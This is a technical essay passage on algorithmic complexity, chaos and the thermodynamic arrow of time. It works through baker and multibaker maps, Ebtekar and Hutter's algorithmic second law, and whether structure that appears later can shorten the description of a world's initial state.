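Brudno's theorem allows exceptions, including the starting points that a description-length prior weights most heavily. One is (1/3, 2/3). In binary, 1/3 is 0.010101… and 2/3 is 0.101010…, so the baker's map sends this point to (2/3, 1/3) and then back again. The record alternates between left and right throughout the history. A program for it needs only the instruction to alternate and the number of steps, n, so its length grows about as fast as log n.

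The map is just as chaotic at this point as anywhere else. A point whose x differs from 1/3 by 2^-1000 would follow a completely different path after about 1,000 steps. The program avoids this divergence because it can compute 1/3 to any number of digits.

A history with a short description can look disorderly. If the point starts at (π − 3, 0), the record of left and right halves looks like a series of coin flips, but describing it takes only about log n bits plus a constant.

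Both starting points are computable points, which Galatolo and colleagues define as points that an algorithm can approximate to any requested accuracy. Although there are infinitely many of them, their total area is zero. Each computable point needs its own program, and all programs can be put in a numbered list, so the points can be listed too. We can cover the first point on the list with a square of area 1/2,000, the next with one of area 1/4,000, and so on, halving the area each time. Together, the squares cover every computable point but have a total area of at most 1/1,000. Starting with a smaller square makes this total as small as we like.

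A starting point chosen at random by area has zero probability of being computable. A description-length prior gives every computable point a positive weight. A point with a 100-bit program gets a weight of about 2^-100, and this doesn't fall as the history gets longer. Suppose the instruction to alternate between left and right takes 30 bits more than an instruction to copy a record stored in the program. The alternating record then has about a billionth of the combined weight of all the patternless records, whether the history lasts 1,000 steps or 10^20. Under the area measure, the alternating record's probability is 2^-1000 after 1,000 steps and halves with every further step.

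This difference matters because the exceptions to Brudno's theorem are rare as measured by volume. According to the theorem, a chaotic history takes h bits per step to describe if the initial state has typical digits, as it almost certainly does under the Statistical Postulate that philosophers usually add to the Past Hypothesis. The theorem doesn't show that typical digits are likely under a description-length prior.

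Ruthenis suggests that later structures might offer a shorter way to specify the growing number of digits, which depends on the same assumption. If the initial state is computable, a fixed program supplies all those digits, so later structures could save at most the length of that program, however long the history lasts. The description that later structures could shorten keeps growing only if the digits are typical.

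### Does the required precision grow forever?

Even if the initial state's digits are typical, the information needed to specify the history may stop growing. The precision formula assumes that the initial state has unlimited fine detail, which is true of real numbers but may not be true of the physical world. Ebtekar extends his model from discrete states to a continuum to give it an unlimited supply of hidden entropy.

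Physics gives reasons to doubt that an initial state holds unlimited information. Jacob Bekenstein argued in 1981 that a region of a given size and energy can hold only a limited amount of entropy. For a sphere containing a liter of air, the limit is about 10^39 bits, far above the air's actual entropy of about 10^24 bits. Quantum theory leads to a similar conclusion for any system with a finite-dimensional state space, because a measurement can perfectly distinguish at most as many states as the space has dimensions.

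Boffetta and colleagues note that if a system has only N possible states, specifying the initial one takes at most about log₂ N bits. The law and the number of steps determine the rest of the history, as in the earlier bound. For example, we could give the baker's map a row of 1,000 digits and join its ends to form a ring. Each step would still bring one digit into view, so a typical record would take one bit per step to describe for the first 1,000 steps. After that, the digits would repeat, and the description would need more bits only to write a larger number of steps.

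In general, the number of bits needed stops growing in this way after about (log₂ N)/h steps. Falcioni, Vulpiani and colleagues tested this in *Coarse-grained probabilistic automata mimicking chaotic systems*, using a chaotic map that reveals about 0.92 bits per step, restricted to grids with up to 4,032 points. Specifying one of 4,032 points takes about 12 bits, so on the largest grid the map should stop revealing new detail after about 13 steps.

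Adding a 5% chance at each step of a random jump to a neighboring grid point kept the entropy of the records growing after the initial detail ran out, but at only about 0.29 bits per step, whatever the size of the grid. With more randomness and many grid points in each cell, the rate approached that of the original continuous map. Random jumps can therefore make a finite system look like a continuous chaotic one. But the new bits come from the jumps instead of the initial state, so a full description has to include them.

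Quantum theory also limits how long a system can behave like a classical chaotic one. Boffetta and colleagues put this time at about (1/λ) ln(I/ħ), where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and I is a typical action of the system, in the same units. For an action of one joule-second, I/ħ is about 10^34, so if errors double every second, the classical description lasts for about 113 seconds. After that, the system's motion starts to show the regularity of a quantum system with a limited number of states. *Discrete Chaos* describes a disagreement among physicists about whether to call any finite system chaotic, but the answer doesn't change the limit on the bit count.

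For ordinary matter, the limit may come very early. A liter of air has about 30 bits of entropy per molecule. Each molecule collides several billion times a second, and a collision can make a small error in its direction hundreds of times larger. By a rough estimate, a few collisions per molecule would use up all 30 bits in about a nanosecond. If the air were isolated and had a finite number of states, the required precision would stop growing before nearly all of its history. Later structures could then save at most the bits needed to specify a single state. An infinite universe would have no such limit, because influences from ever more distant regions could keep bringing in new digits of the initial state.

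## How can a reversible law look random and one-directional from above?

In a chaotic system, details of the initial state that are too small to notice at first eventually determine what happens. An observer who sees only which cell the system is in doesn't know those details, so the system can appear to move at random even though it follows an exact law.

In the simplest kind of apparent randomness, the probabilities for the next cell depend only on the present cell, not on earlier ones. A coarse-graining with this property is called Markovian, and its sequence of cells is a Markov chain. Ebtekar and Hutter get the probabilities from volumes. If a quarter of cell A's volume moves into cell B in one step, a system in A has a 1/4 probability of moving to B.

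Many coarse-grainings fail this test. Suppose a bead moves around a ring of ten sites, one site per step and always in the same direction. If the cells record the site but not the direction, half of the states in each cell move clockwise and half counterclockwise. But anyone who saw the bead's previous site knows exactly where it will go next, so the past helps predict the next cell even when the present cell is known.

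Under the earlier bound, a reversible law and one exact state generate the whole history, however long it is. If noise really entered at each step, a program would also have to contain the outcome of every random event. An outcome with probability p takes about log(1/p) bits, so the description would keep growing, and one simple moment would no longer be enough to keep it short. A deterministic law seen through a Markovian coarse-graining can produce the same records as noise, but whether those records take as many bits to describe depends on the details that the coarse-graining hides.

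### The multibaker map

The physicist Pierre Gaspard introduced the multibaker map in 1992 as a reversible law whose coarse states take a random walk. Altaner and Vollmer extended it to arbitrary Markov chains in *A microscopic perspective on stochastic thermodynamics* (2012), and Ebtekar and Hutter present a simpler version. A state in their version has a visible part, the coarse state x, and a hidden part, a row of digits that is endless in both directions. A dot marks the current place in the row. Each step has two stages:

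1. The dot moves one place to the right, as in the baker's map.
2. A fixed reversible rule acts on x and the digit that the dot has just passed. It may change either or both.

Ebtekar gives an example in which x is a whole number and the digits run from 0 to 3, like the rolls of a four-sided die. If the digit is 0, x goes down by one. If it is 3, x goes up by one. If it is 1 or 2, x stays the same. The rule leaves the digit itself unchanged. Four steps from x = 5 might go as follows:

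| Step | Hidden row | Digit used | x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | …2 0 . 3 1 0 3 2… | | 5 |
| 1 | …2 0 3 . 1 0 3 2… | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | …2 0 3 1 . 0 3 2… | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | …2 0 3 1 0 . 3 2… | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | …2 0 3 1 0 3 . 2… | 3 | 6 |

The final state contains everything needed to run the steps backward. The digit just left of the dot is 3, so x must have gone up from 5 to 6 in the last step. Moving the dot back one place reveals a 0, so x went down from 6 to 5 in the step before. Two more steps back return x to its starting value of 5.

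Suppose the starting digits are independent of one another and of x, and each is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. Every step uses a digit that has not yet affected anything, so x goes down with probability 1/4, stays the same with probability 1/2 and goes up with probability 1/4, regardless of its earlier values. The coarse state therefore behaves exactly like a Markov chain, although the only randomness is in the initial condition.

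If every digit is 0, the same law makes x fall by one at each step: 5, 4, 3, 2 and so on. If the digits alternate between 3 and 0, x moves back and forth between 6 and 5. The volumes still give probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, but neither history looks like a random walk.

If the digits were those of π in base 4, x would appear to wander just as it does with fair dice, but the history would have a short description, as in the baker's map. A walk of 1,000 steps driven by typical digits takes about 1,500 bits to describe, or 1.5 per step. A walk driven by the digits of π, or by all zeros, takes only a fixed number of bits plus about ten to specify the number of steps.

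Other rules produce other Markov chains. Ebtekar and Hutter show that their version can reproduce any chain whose probabilities are multiples of 1/m, where m is the number of possible digits, as long as the probabilities of moving into each state add up to 1. The probabilities of moving out of a state add up to 1 in every Markov chain, but the condition on moving in is an additional one that reflects the conservation of volume, since several cells of equal size can't all fit into one of them.

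### The algorithmic second law

Measuring disorder at the coarse level requires a quantity that takes account of the size of the cells. In 1994, the computer scientist Péter Gács defined the algorithmic entropy of a cell x as

S(x) = K(x) + log π(x),

where π(x) is the cell's volume. The first term is the number of bits needed to name the cell, and the second measures how much detail the cell leaves out. If the cells are macrostates of a gas, the first term is small and S is close to the Boltzmann entropy. If the cells are tiny and equal in size, we can use their volume as the unit. The second term is then zero, and S is simply K.

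Ebtekar and Hutter show why the volume matters with a system that alternates between one large cell and a random choice among many small ones. Suppose the large cell has a volume of 2^1000 and there are 2^1000 small cells, each with a volume of 1. K is almost zero in the large cell and about 1,000 bits in a typical small one, so it rises and falls forever, while S stays at about 1,000 bits.

The algorithmic second law says that S rarely falls by much. Let x be the cell at one time and y the cell at a later time. If the coarse-graining is Markovian and the law conserves volume, then for any δ between 0 and 1,

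Pr[S(x) − S(y) > log(1/δ) + c] < δ,

where c is a constant that depends only on the computer. With δ = 2^-20, for example, a fall of more than 20 bits plus the constant has a probability of less than one in a million. Both entropies here assume that the computer already has the transition probabilities for the interval between the two times. Otherwise, the permitted fall also includes K(t), the number of bits needed to specify the length of the interval. This extra term allows for a deterministic system that returns to a simple state after a very long cycle, as in Zurek's model, but it is negligible for any ordinary length of time.

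The law follows from a theorem that Leonid Levin published in 1984, and a counting argument gives the main idea. Suppose the cells are equal in size and x has a one in 1,024 chance of turning into a simpler cell y. The probabilities of moving into y add up to 1, so at most 1,024 cells can have that large a chance of turning into it. We can therefore identify x by describing y and adding ten bits to say which of those cells it was, so x can't be more than about ten bits more complex than y. The full proof also shows that a large drop in complexity remains unlikely even after adding up the chances of reaching each simple cell, because there are too few of them.

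With a different rule, the multibaker map gives an example of the law both holding and failing. Let x be a memory of 1,000 bits, and let the hidden digits be 0s and 1s. At each step, the memory's first bit moves into the hidden row, and a hidden digit moves to the end of the memory. If the memory starts with all zeros and the hidden digits are typical, K(x) rises by about one bit per step. After 1,000 steps, the memory is full of typical digits, and its entropy levels off at about 1,000 bits.

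Suppose instead that the memory starts with typical digits and the hidden row contains only zeros. The memory then fills with zeros, and its entropy falls from about 1,000 bits to almost nothing. This fall is as consistent with the microscopic law as the rise was. If the hidden digits were random, the next 1,000 would all be zero with probability 2^-1000, which is about the probability the second law allows for a fall of this size. Simple hidden digits can therefore make a disordered world more orderly, as well as remove the randomness.

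All the entropy that the memory gains comes from the hidden digits. For this reason, Ebtekar and Hutter disagree with Janzing and colleagues, who attributed the second law to the algorithmic independence of the initial state and the dynamical law. A short reversible law can hardly change the complexity of an exact state, so Ebtekar and Hutter conclude that a large rise in entropy requires randomness at the coarse level.

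### Why does the reverse look different?

When a vase falls, we can predict when it will hit the floor, and although we can't predict where each piece will land, the pieces follow a definite statistical pattern. We can make this forecast from the vase and its surroundings alone. Ebtekar and Hutter contrast this with a film of the fall played backward, in which scattered pieces all start moving toward each other at the same moment. Nothing near any one piece shows when this will happen, and the best clue might be a conversation at a neighbor's house about the accident.

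The random walk has the same asymmetry. Going forward, x always moves down, stays the same or moves up with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Going backward, the probability that x was at a, given that it is now at b, is

p(a → b) × Pr(a at the earlier time) / Pr(b now),

where p(a → b) is the forward probability of moving from a to b. Suppose the walk started at 5. If x is at 6 after one step, it was certainly at 5 before. If x is at 6 after two steps, it is equally likely to have been at 5 or 6, and it can't have been at 7. The reversed walk is still a Markov chain, but its probabilities change with the time since the start, so no single rule describes every step.

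Ebtekar explains the difference in terms of fresh and used dice. Each forward step uses a fresh digit, unrelated to x, while each backward step uses a digit that helped put x where it is. Together, the used digits return x to its starting point. The reversed vase depends on similar correlations, spread among the molecules of the vase, the floor and the air.

The direction of time therefore comes from the starting condition, not from the law. If we run the multibaker map backward past its starting moment, it begins to use the digits to the left of the original dot. These are also fresh, so x wanders at random in that direction too. Ebtekar compares the past to "down", which points toward the center of the Earth from wherever a person stands. The past likewise always points toward the moment when the hidden digits were independent of the coarse state. The assumption about the digits at that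 moment serves as this model's Past Hypothesis.

### Shared information and lasting order

Ebtekar and Hutter prove a companion law about the information that two systems share. The algorithmic mutual information of x and y, I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y), is the number of bits saved by describing them together. If two systems evolve without interacting, and their sources of randomness are independent, their mutual information tends not to increase. The probability that it rises by more than log(1/δ) bits, plus a constant, is less than δ.

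Suppose two of the 1,000-bit memories start with the same typical string, so they share about 1,000 bits. If each then takes in digits from its own random hidden row, they share about 400 bits after 600 steps and almost none after 1,000. They can't regain this shared information without interacting, except by an extremely unlikely coincidence. Ebtekar and Hutter conclude that any information two separate systems share now must come from a common cause in the past.

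This affects the saving that Ruthenis expected from high-level descriptions, because that saving comes from information shared among the parts of a structure. The atoms in a crystal fragment keep sharing information about its position because they keep exerting forces on one another. If they stopped interacting while random disturbances continued, the shared information would gradually fade. In a noisy world, a lasting structure needs something that keeps renewing the information its parts share.

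The second law allows this because it limits only the total entropy. Daniel C, who has worked with Ebtekar, describes three ways for an agent to make part of its surroundings more orderly. It can release heat into the environment, store information about the disorder in its own memory, or use information it already shares with the system it is ordering. The third way need not produce any entropy. If an agent's memory and another system both contain the string x, the agent can use its copy to reset the other system reversibly to zeros. Describing the pair takes K(x) bits, to within a constant, both before and after the reset, although the other system has become much simpler.

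### When are real systems approximately Markovian?

Ebtekar and Hutter prove their second law for systems with an exactly Markovian coarse-graining. They say that when realistic systems come close enough is still an open problem. The usual macrostates of temperature and pressure may work for a gas that mixes quickly, but they fail for a computer, because two computers at the same temperature can behave quite differently if their memories contain different programs. A suitable coarse-graining therefore has to distinguish the memory states. More generally, the states within each cell should mix much faster than the system moves from one cell to another.

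*A Rigorous Foundation for Stochastic Thermodynamics via the Microcanonical Ensemble* (Xing, 2025) makes this idea precise for a small system in contact with a much larger one, such as a tiny particle suspended in a fluid. If the fluid settles into equilibrium much faster than the particle moves, its state doesn't depend on the particle's earlier path. The particle's motion is then Markovian, even if it interacts strongly with the fluid. However, Xing assumes that the coarse-grained motion of the particle and fluid together is already Markovian. He calls a general derivation from deterministic mechanics an "outstanding and difficult open problem".

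Other recent work also starts from randomness. *Universal bounds on entropy production from fluctuating coarse-grained trajectories* (2025) derives limits on entropy production from partial observations, but assumes random Markovian motion at some deeper level. *A Finite-Lag Markov Chain Model for Coarse-Graining Linear SDEs* (2026) starts with linear differential equations that include random noise. The few variables kept in a simplified model usually have memory even when the full system has none, so the paper approximates their behavior at fixed time intervals with a Markov chain. *Non-equilibrium functional inequalities for finite Markov chains* (2026) studies the error from treating the states within each cell as if they had already reached equilibrium. These results help simplify a random process, but they don't explain how a deterministic law produces one.

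An older theorem by John Kemeny and Laurie Snell shows why that is harder. As *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) explains, grouping the states of a finite Markov chain gives another Markov chain for every initial distribution only if the grouping is "strongly lumpable", meaning that all states in a cell have the same probability of moving to any given other cell. A deterministic law is a Markov chain in which every transition probability is 0 or 1, so strong lumpability requires all states in a cell to move to the same next cell, which leaves no randomness at the coarse level. A deterministic law can therefore look random only for some initial distributions, and any derivation must include an assumption about the initial state.

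### Does limited precision amount to injected noise?

Ruthenis returned to the original argument after reading Ebtekar and Hutter's paper. In Ruthenis's view, nobody can specify the initial state with infinite precision, so pseudo-randomness effectively enters at every step, and locating later states takes more and more bits. If a later state has some other regularity, describing it through that regularity may take fewer bits. Ruthenis took this to restore the claim that histories which "abstract well" throughout are simpler.

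The multibaker map supports the first part of this reading. A program that contains only the rule and the starting value x = 5 can't produce the walk. It also needs the hidden digits, and typical digits add about 1.5 bits per step to its length. But the theorem assumes random digits and does not derive them from simplicity. An observer's limited precision doesn't make the hidden digits complex, because a program can contain a short formula for digits that no observer could measure. If the digits are only pseudo-random, like those of π, a later regularity would barely shorten the program.

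Ebtekar weakens the assumption of uniform digits by showing that, for variants of the multibaker map, any continuous initial distribution eventually produces Markovian behavior. But a continuous distribution, like the area measure for the baker's map, assigns zero probability to the computable starting points that a description-length prior favors, so this gap remains.

If the hidden digits had a short description, an ideal learner that favored short programs could discover it from the coarse history alone and then predict every later step of what had looked like a random walk. A participant in the discussion with Ruthenis pointed out that the injected-noise argument therefore implies, at least in principle, that no such learner would succeed in our world. This would be hard to check, because failing to find a short program doesn't show that there isn't one.

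The prior doesn't rule out typical digits either, because the patternless rows keep their combined weight as the history gets longer. It therefore allows both worlds whose hidden digits come from a short program and worlds where the description grows and later structure can shorten it.

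## Can structure that appears later shorten the description of the beginning?

In a chaotic world whose initial state has typical digits, a longer history requires more of those digits. Ruthenis's precision argument is that describing later structures can specify the digits in fewer bits than listing them would. For a particular high-level system to exist a thousand steps from now, many fine details of the present state have to line up, so learning that it will exist reveals a lot about those details. If naming the system takes fewer bits than its existence reveals, naming it shortens the description of the beginning. Structures further in the future depend on digits further down the list. Ruthenis concluded that the simplest initial state for a long history would be one that produces easily described structures throughout.

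Ruthenis had earlier made a similar point about galaxies. Even if the early universe looks patternless, a program could describe a later state in which galaxies have formed, give its date, and run the law backward to the beginning. A participant in the discussion found it odd that a simple future state could determine the whole past, because processes that end in a simple state usually get there by destroying information. Ruthenis replied that reversible laws don't destroy information. Reversibility therefore lets the program work, but it doesn't show that the program is shorter than one that lists the digits of the initial state.

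### Counting the bits

The discussion compared these only intuitively, but a few standard inequalities are enough to work out the comparison. Suppose the world has finitely many possible states. Let B be a macrostate at the start, such as "all the molecules are on the left", and let A be a macrostate at step n, such as "a crystal has formed".

A reversible law never sends two states to the same successor, so as many starting states lead to A as there are states in A. Someone who learns only that the world will be in A at step n therefore still needs log|A| bits to identify the starting state. For the same reason, as Daniel C points out, a reversible law can't send all of a world's possible states into a small set of targets.

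If the program has already named B, it needs to consider only the states in B that lead to A. Let P be the fraction of B that does so. That leaves P|B| candidates, and picking one takes log|B| − log(1/P) bits. Knowing A has therefore supplied log(1/P) bits of the starting state. But the program also has to name A. This takes K(A | B, U, n) bits, the length of the shortest program that describes A on a computer that already has B, the law U and the number n. The net saving is

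saving = log(1/P) − K(A | B, U, n).

If nothing else in the program specifies n, the program has to pay for that too.

The saving can't be much below zero. Ebtekar and Hutter use the standard result that, when a program can compute a probability distribution, naming an outcome of probability p takes at most log(1/p) bits plus a constant. The macrostates at step n have such a distribution, because a program can run the law on every state in B and count how many end up in each macrostate. It can then give likelier macrostates shorter names, such as a one-bit name for one with P = 1/2 and a ten-bit name for one with P = 1/1,024.

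The saving is also unlikely to be large. A macrostate saves more than s bits only if P is less than 2^−s times 2^−K(A | B, U, n). By Kraft's inequality, the weights 2^−K of all possible macrostates add up to less than 1, so the probabilities of all the macrostates that save more than s bits add up to less than 2^−s. If the starting state is a random member of B, the chance that the macrostate at step n saves more than 20 bits is less than one in a million.

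This limit holds however the structures are chosen. They can overlap or belong to different levels, because the sum of their probabilities is always at least as large as the chance of reaching at least one of them. A combination, such as a crystal at step 100 and a crack in it at step 900, picks out a smaller set of starting states with its own probability and description. If the description includes the times, the limit covers every moment of the history at once. Many layers of structure over a long history are therefore subject to the same one-in-a-million limit as a single crystal.

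A longer history can contain more coincidences, but the program needs more bits to specify when they happen. Ebtekar and Hutter apply their second law to a history of 10^(10^20) steps. They find a probability below one in 10^(10^20) that entropy would ever fall by 0.013 joules per kelvin or more, an amount that is under 0.2% of the entropy of a liter of air.

### An example with 1,000 bits

Suppose a world has 1,000 cells, each either empty or full, and B contains every possible arrangement. A typical starting state then takes 1,000 bits to describe. The table compares this with the number of bits a program needs if it can use some further fact about the history. The table leaves out the law, the date and small constants.

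| Fact about the history | P | Bits revealed | Bits to name it | Bits for the starting state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nearly certain later structure | 0.99 | 0.01 | about 0 | 1,000 |
| One of about a million equally likely later structures | 2^-20 | 20 | 20 | 1,000 |
| A surprising later structure | 2^-200 | 200 | 40 | 840 |
| All cells empty at the start | 2^-1000 | 1,000 | 20 | 20 |

The surprising structure could be that the first 200 cells are all empty at step n. The program uses 40 bits to state this condition and 800 bits to pick one of the 2^800 arrangements that satisfy it. It then runs the law backward to find the starting state. That state may look patternless, so Ruthenis is right that a later structure can reveal a shorter description of the starting state that nobody could see at the beginning.

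But a 160-bit saving also gives a reason to doubt that the starting state was a random member of B. Ebtekar and Hutter explain that a gap of this kind is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. The ratio compares the assumed distribution with a universal alternative that gives simple states more probability, and here it favors the alternative by 2^160 to 1. Later structure shortens the description only when it is a coincidence, one that the earlier macrostate gave no reason to expect.

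Starting with every cell empty saves 980 bits, far more than the surprising structure does. This saving doesn't depend on what happens afterwards. The empty cells might develop into a world with many levels of structure under one law and stay empty forever under another. If the two laws are equally long, the two histories have equally short descriptions.

### Why do lasting structures reveal so little?

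The table's first row describes most of the structures we call robust. Suppose a builder can make a house from materials scattered anywhere around a site. The finished house then reveals almost nothing about where each plank was before. Under a reversible law, that information still exists, but it is now in the heat, the footprints and the builder's memory, so the house itself doesn't help a program recover it.

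Other structures do depend on fine details, and these usually belong in the second row. For example, a child inherits one chromosome from each of the mother's 23 pairs and one from each of the father's, which gives 2^46 possible combinations even if we ignore the exchange of segments within pairs. For a particular child to exist, 46 bits of detail had to line up, but specifying which of the possible children was born also takes 46 bits. With other details, a different child would have been born, and the world would have had just as much structure.

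The same is true of Ruthenis's galaxies. A map of them provides a lot of information about how matter was spread in the early universe, because slightly denser regions attracted more matter. But if the map provides a million bits of information about that early pattern and takes a million bits to describe, starting from it saves no bits. Regularities in the map, such as the typical distance between galaxies, don't help if the law and the early macrostate already predict them.

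Later copies of a structure don't shorten the description of the beginning either. Once a program has described a genome at one time, the law determines which copies of it exist later. The program doesn't need to list those copies, even if they contain billions of repeated letters.

The precision argument therefore relies too heavily on high-level structure. A structure is robust if it appears despite differences in low-level detail, so its appearance provides little information about that detail. Only a structure that is both easy to describe and hard to reach could provide more information about the detail than is needed to describe the structure itself.

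### One history's weight and a class's weight

A saving of 160 bits multiplies the weight of a single history by 2^160. But only one starting state in 2^200 leads to the 200 empty cells, so these histories together have about 2^-40 times the weight of the typical ones. The 40 is the number of bits needed to describe the structure.

As with the records of coin flips, typical histories keep their combined weight however long they get. Among worlds with the same simple law, the same simple starting macrostate and typical digits, every history has nearly the same weight. The share of these histories that stay structured is therefore the fraction of starting states from which the law maintains structure. If the law maintains structure from 99% of the starting states, structured histories have 99% of the weight.

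For a gas released into an empty box, almost all typical digits lead to equilibrium, so within that class the initial order almost certainly disappears. A law that includes gravity may turn nearly every smooth beginning into galaxies and stars. If so, structure is almost certain for as long as the dynamics can sustain it. In both cases, simplicity helps select the law and the starting macrostate, and the dynamics then determine what happens to the structure.

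This also affects Ruthenis's argument about random walks. Suppose two laws each take 500 bits and have equally simple starting macrostates. Under the first law, almost any typical digits lead to the same orderly high-level history. Under the second, the high level follows the random walk of the multibaker map. Each step uses 1.5 bits, so there are about 2^1500 typical walks of 1,000 steps. The orderly history has about 2^1500 times the weight of any one walk, as Ruthenis expected, but all the walks together have about as much weight as the orderly history. Someone who has not examined the world should therefore consider the two laws about equally likely.

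One could object that K is the wrong measure because it depends only on the shortest program. *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* proposes adding up the weights of all the programs that produce the same result. Suppose the only programs consistent with the evidence are one 4-bit program that predicts a 0 and three 5-bit programs that predict a 1. A learner that uses only the shortest program predicts 0. But the total weights are 1/16 for 0 and 3/32 for 1, so a learner that uses all the programs gives odds of three to two in favor of 1.

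As the essay acknowledges, the two measures differ by at most a constant for finite strings. This holds even though counting every program seems to suit robust structure, since many different sets of digits lead to the same high-level history. If many long programs together give a high-level history a large weight, it also has a short program. In the example with two laws, that program would contain the first law and the starting macrostate, and compute the most likely high-level history without using any particular digits. The random walks don't each have a short program, but adding up programs doesn't reduce their combined weight.

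To show that simplicity favors lasting structure, Ruthenis would need a separate argument that short laws usually maintain structure from most simple initial states. The precision argument compares different initial states under a fixed law, so it can't show whether short laws do this.

### What would a preference for simple later states predict?

Suppose the gas of a thousand molecules starts in the left half of its box, fills the whole box, and must return to the left half at the final step. Only about one in 2^1000 of the possible starting states leads to this. But the extra condition may take only 20 bits to state, because it repeats the starting condition at a later time. Each history that satisfies it would then take about 980 fewer bits to describe, and together these histories would have about a millionth of the weight of the histories described without the condition. If all starting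 states were equally likely, their share would be 2^-1000. A description-length prior thus gives simple endings far more weight than ordinary statistical mechanics does.

In a world with such an ending, entropy would fall toward the future target. Physicists have studied this possibility for other reasons. *Does a Computer have an Arrow of Time?* (2007) describes Lawrence Schulman's work on universes that must be in a special state at both ends. If reaching equilibrium takes much less than half the universe's lifetime, the early period looks just like an ordinary universe with rising entropy, and entropy falls in the final period. In between, according to *Observation of the Final Boundary Condition*, the system stays in equilibrium for a time.

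A shorter lifetime gives a result closer to the one Ruthenis wanted. If the system has no time to reach equilibrium and return, having to meet the final condition holds back its approach to equilibrium. Its state then probably keeps resembling the orderly states at the two ends. Order lasts throughout such a history, but only because the initial details are matched to both the law and the time when the history ends.

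Janzing and colleagues express this kind of fine-tuning as information shared between the initial state and the dynamics. In the earlier example with 200 empty cells, the starting state may need the full 1,000 bits on its own, but someone who knows the law and the date can describe it in 840. The independence postulate of Janzing and colleagues rules out the shorter descriptions Ruthenis needs. A description-length prior doesn't include that postulate, so worlds with this fine-tuning keep the modest share calculated above.

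Evidence about the real universe is harder to interpret, because a final condition in the distant future might have little effect on the present. *Two Types of Temporal Symmetry in the Laws of Nature* (2025) adopts a low-entropy final condition to avoid building a direction of time into its theory, and assumes that the condition's exact details hardly affect what we observe now. *Time Symmetry and Asymmetry in Quantum Mechanics and Quantum Cosmology* finds that if the end is much further away than the beginning, the effects on ordinary matter may be too small to rule out such a condition. It also discusses an argument by Davies and Twamley that electromagnetic radiation could provide a test accurate enough to do so.

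Even then, the structures around us would not be evidence of a future target. Stars and organisms form while total entropy is rising, and they don't require the molecules of the early universe to have been arranged specifically to produce them. A preference for simple later states would instead lead to events like scattered gas gathering in one half of a box at a time that nothing in its visible state explained.

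### Would an ideal learner discover simple digits?

The precision argument can succeed only if the initial digits are complex. It therefore implies that an ideal learner that saw only the macrostates could never work out the hidden digits. A participant drew the same prediction from the injected-noise argument.

Suppose a 200-bit program generates the hidden digits behind the multibaker map's random walk, while the hypothesis that they are rolls of fair dice takes 50 bits. At first the learner strongly prefers the dice hypothesis because it is 150 bits shorter. But it gives each observed step an average probability of about 2^-1.5, while the program predicts every step correctly. After 100 steps, this difference in prediction cancels the difference in length, and the two hypotheses are about equally probable. After 200 steps, the odds are about 2^150 to 1 in favor of the program. The learner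 can then compute the hidden digits, including those that have not yet affected the walk.

The participant thought that a description of this kind would probably also be shorter than one based on high-level abstractions. This is clearly true for a long enough walk, because the digits take a fixed 200 bits, while a description based on an abstraction that leaves the walk's direction open needs more corrections as the walk continues.

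A successful learner would therefore refute the precision argument, but no experiment could prove that the digits are complex. Ebtekar and Hutter explain why with Chaitin's incompleteness theorem. If we could compute a large lower bound on the complexity of particular strings, a short program could search for a string with such a bound and print it. That program would be a short description of the string, which contradicts the bound.

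The same participant also worried that, under a prior that favors histories for their high-level structure, it would be very surprising for the fundamental laws of physics to be as simple as they are. If the high-level structure shortens the description, there seems to be no need for the fundamental laws to be short.

The program in the precision argument partly answers this, because it still contains the fundamental law and uses it to work backward from the later structures. Each extra bit in that law halves the history's weight, however complex the digits are. But complicated laws, like typical digits, are so numerous that their combined weight can be significant even though each one has little. The combined weight of all the laws that need 1,000 bits is smaller than that of the simplest laws by a factor that depends mainly on the few bits needed to state the number 1,000. A description-length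 prior therefore favors any one short law over any one long law by a huge margin, but favors short laws as a group much less strongly. The simplicity of physics therefore remains somewhat surprising, whether or not high-level structure shortens the description of the beginning.

### The best case left for Ruthenis

The most promising route starts from a suggestion the original commenter made alongside the objection. If the world constantly takes in noise, the full history is complex regardless of what happens at higher levels, but high-level structure may still be common because it survives the noise better than other patterns do. Typical digits can serve as the noise. Structure is then common because most sets of digits don't destroy it, even though it saves no bits.

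This would support Ruthenis's conclusion without the precision argument, at least for worlds with the right dynamics. It requires evidence that laws like ours produce and maintain structure from most typical versions of a simple beginning. Physicists can investigate this for particular laws, but it would be much harder to show for short laws in general, since many of the shortest produce nothing that could count as layered.

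Ruthenis could also appeal to a rule that imposes order at all times. Suppose a chaotic world has an unlimited supply of typical digits, and a 30-bit rule requires its gas to return to the left half of the box every million steps. The rule saves about 1,000 bits at each return, so the total saving grows without limit as the history gets longer. This is the growing advantage described in the precision argument. But the number of starting states that obey the rule shrinks just as quickly, so worlds with the rule have only about a billionth of the weight of worlds without it.

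Even a prior probability of a billionth is enough for an observer in such a world to learn the rule almost at once. Without the rule, the gas's first return would have a probability of about 2^-1000, so after seeing it, the observer should consider the rule about 2^970 times more likely than chance and expect the gas to return again. Ruthenis similarly remarked that if a simple program accounts for long stretches of a history, the regularities people infer from the past probably still hold in the present. A description-length prior supports this kind of learning.

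But it supports a belief in lasting order only after we have observed order that the known law doesn't explain. If the law and the early macrostate already make it nearly certain that a mountain will still be there tomorrow, a separate rule that preserves mountains would lengthen the program and save almost nothing.

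## Does it matter whether one describes the whole world or one observer's view?

The bit counts so far are for a world with one history. Under quantum theory, a world may have a vast number of histories, and describing all of them together can take far fewer bits than describing any one. Ruthenis noticed this during the discussion and suggested that a very simple first state might generate every possible history. Any further bits would then only specify which history is ours.

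Tegmark (1996), in *Does the Universe in Fact Contain Almost No Information?*, had worked out this idea almost thirty years earlier. In quantum theory, a system's wavefunction assigns a complex number to each possible arrangement of its parts, and the Schrödinger equation determines how these numbers change. Many textbooks add that a measurement makes the wavefunction collapse at random to a single outcome. Tegmark used Hugh Everett's 1957 interpretation, in which the wavefunction never collapses and every outcome occurs in a separate branch.

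### From a simple wavefunction to a complex view

Tegmark assumed that the wavefunction of the universe was simple shortly after the big bang. It might have been something like the vacuum state of a field theory, which takes few bits to describe because defining the theory also defines its vacuum.

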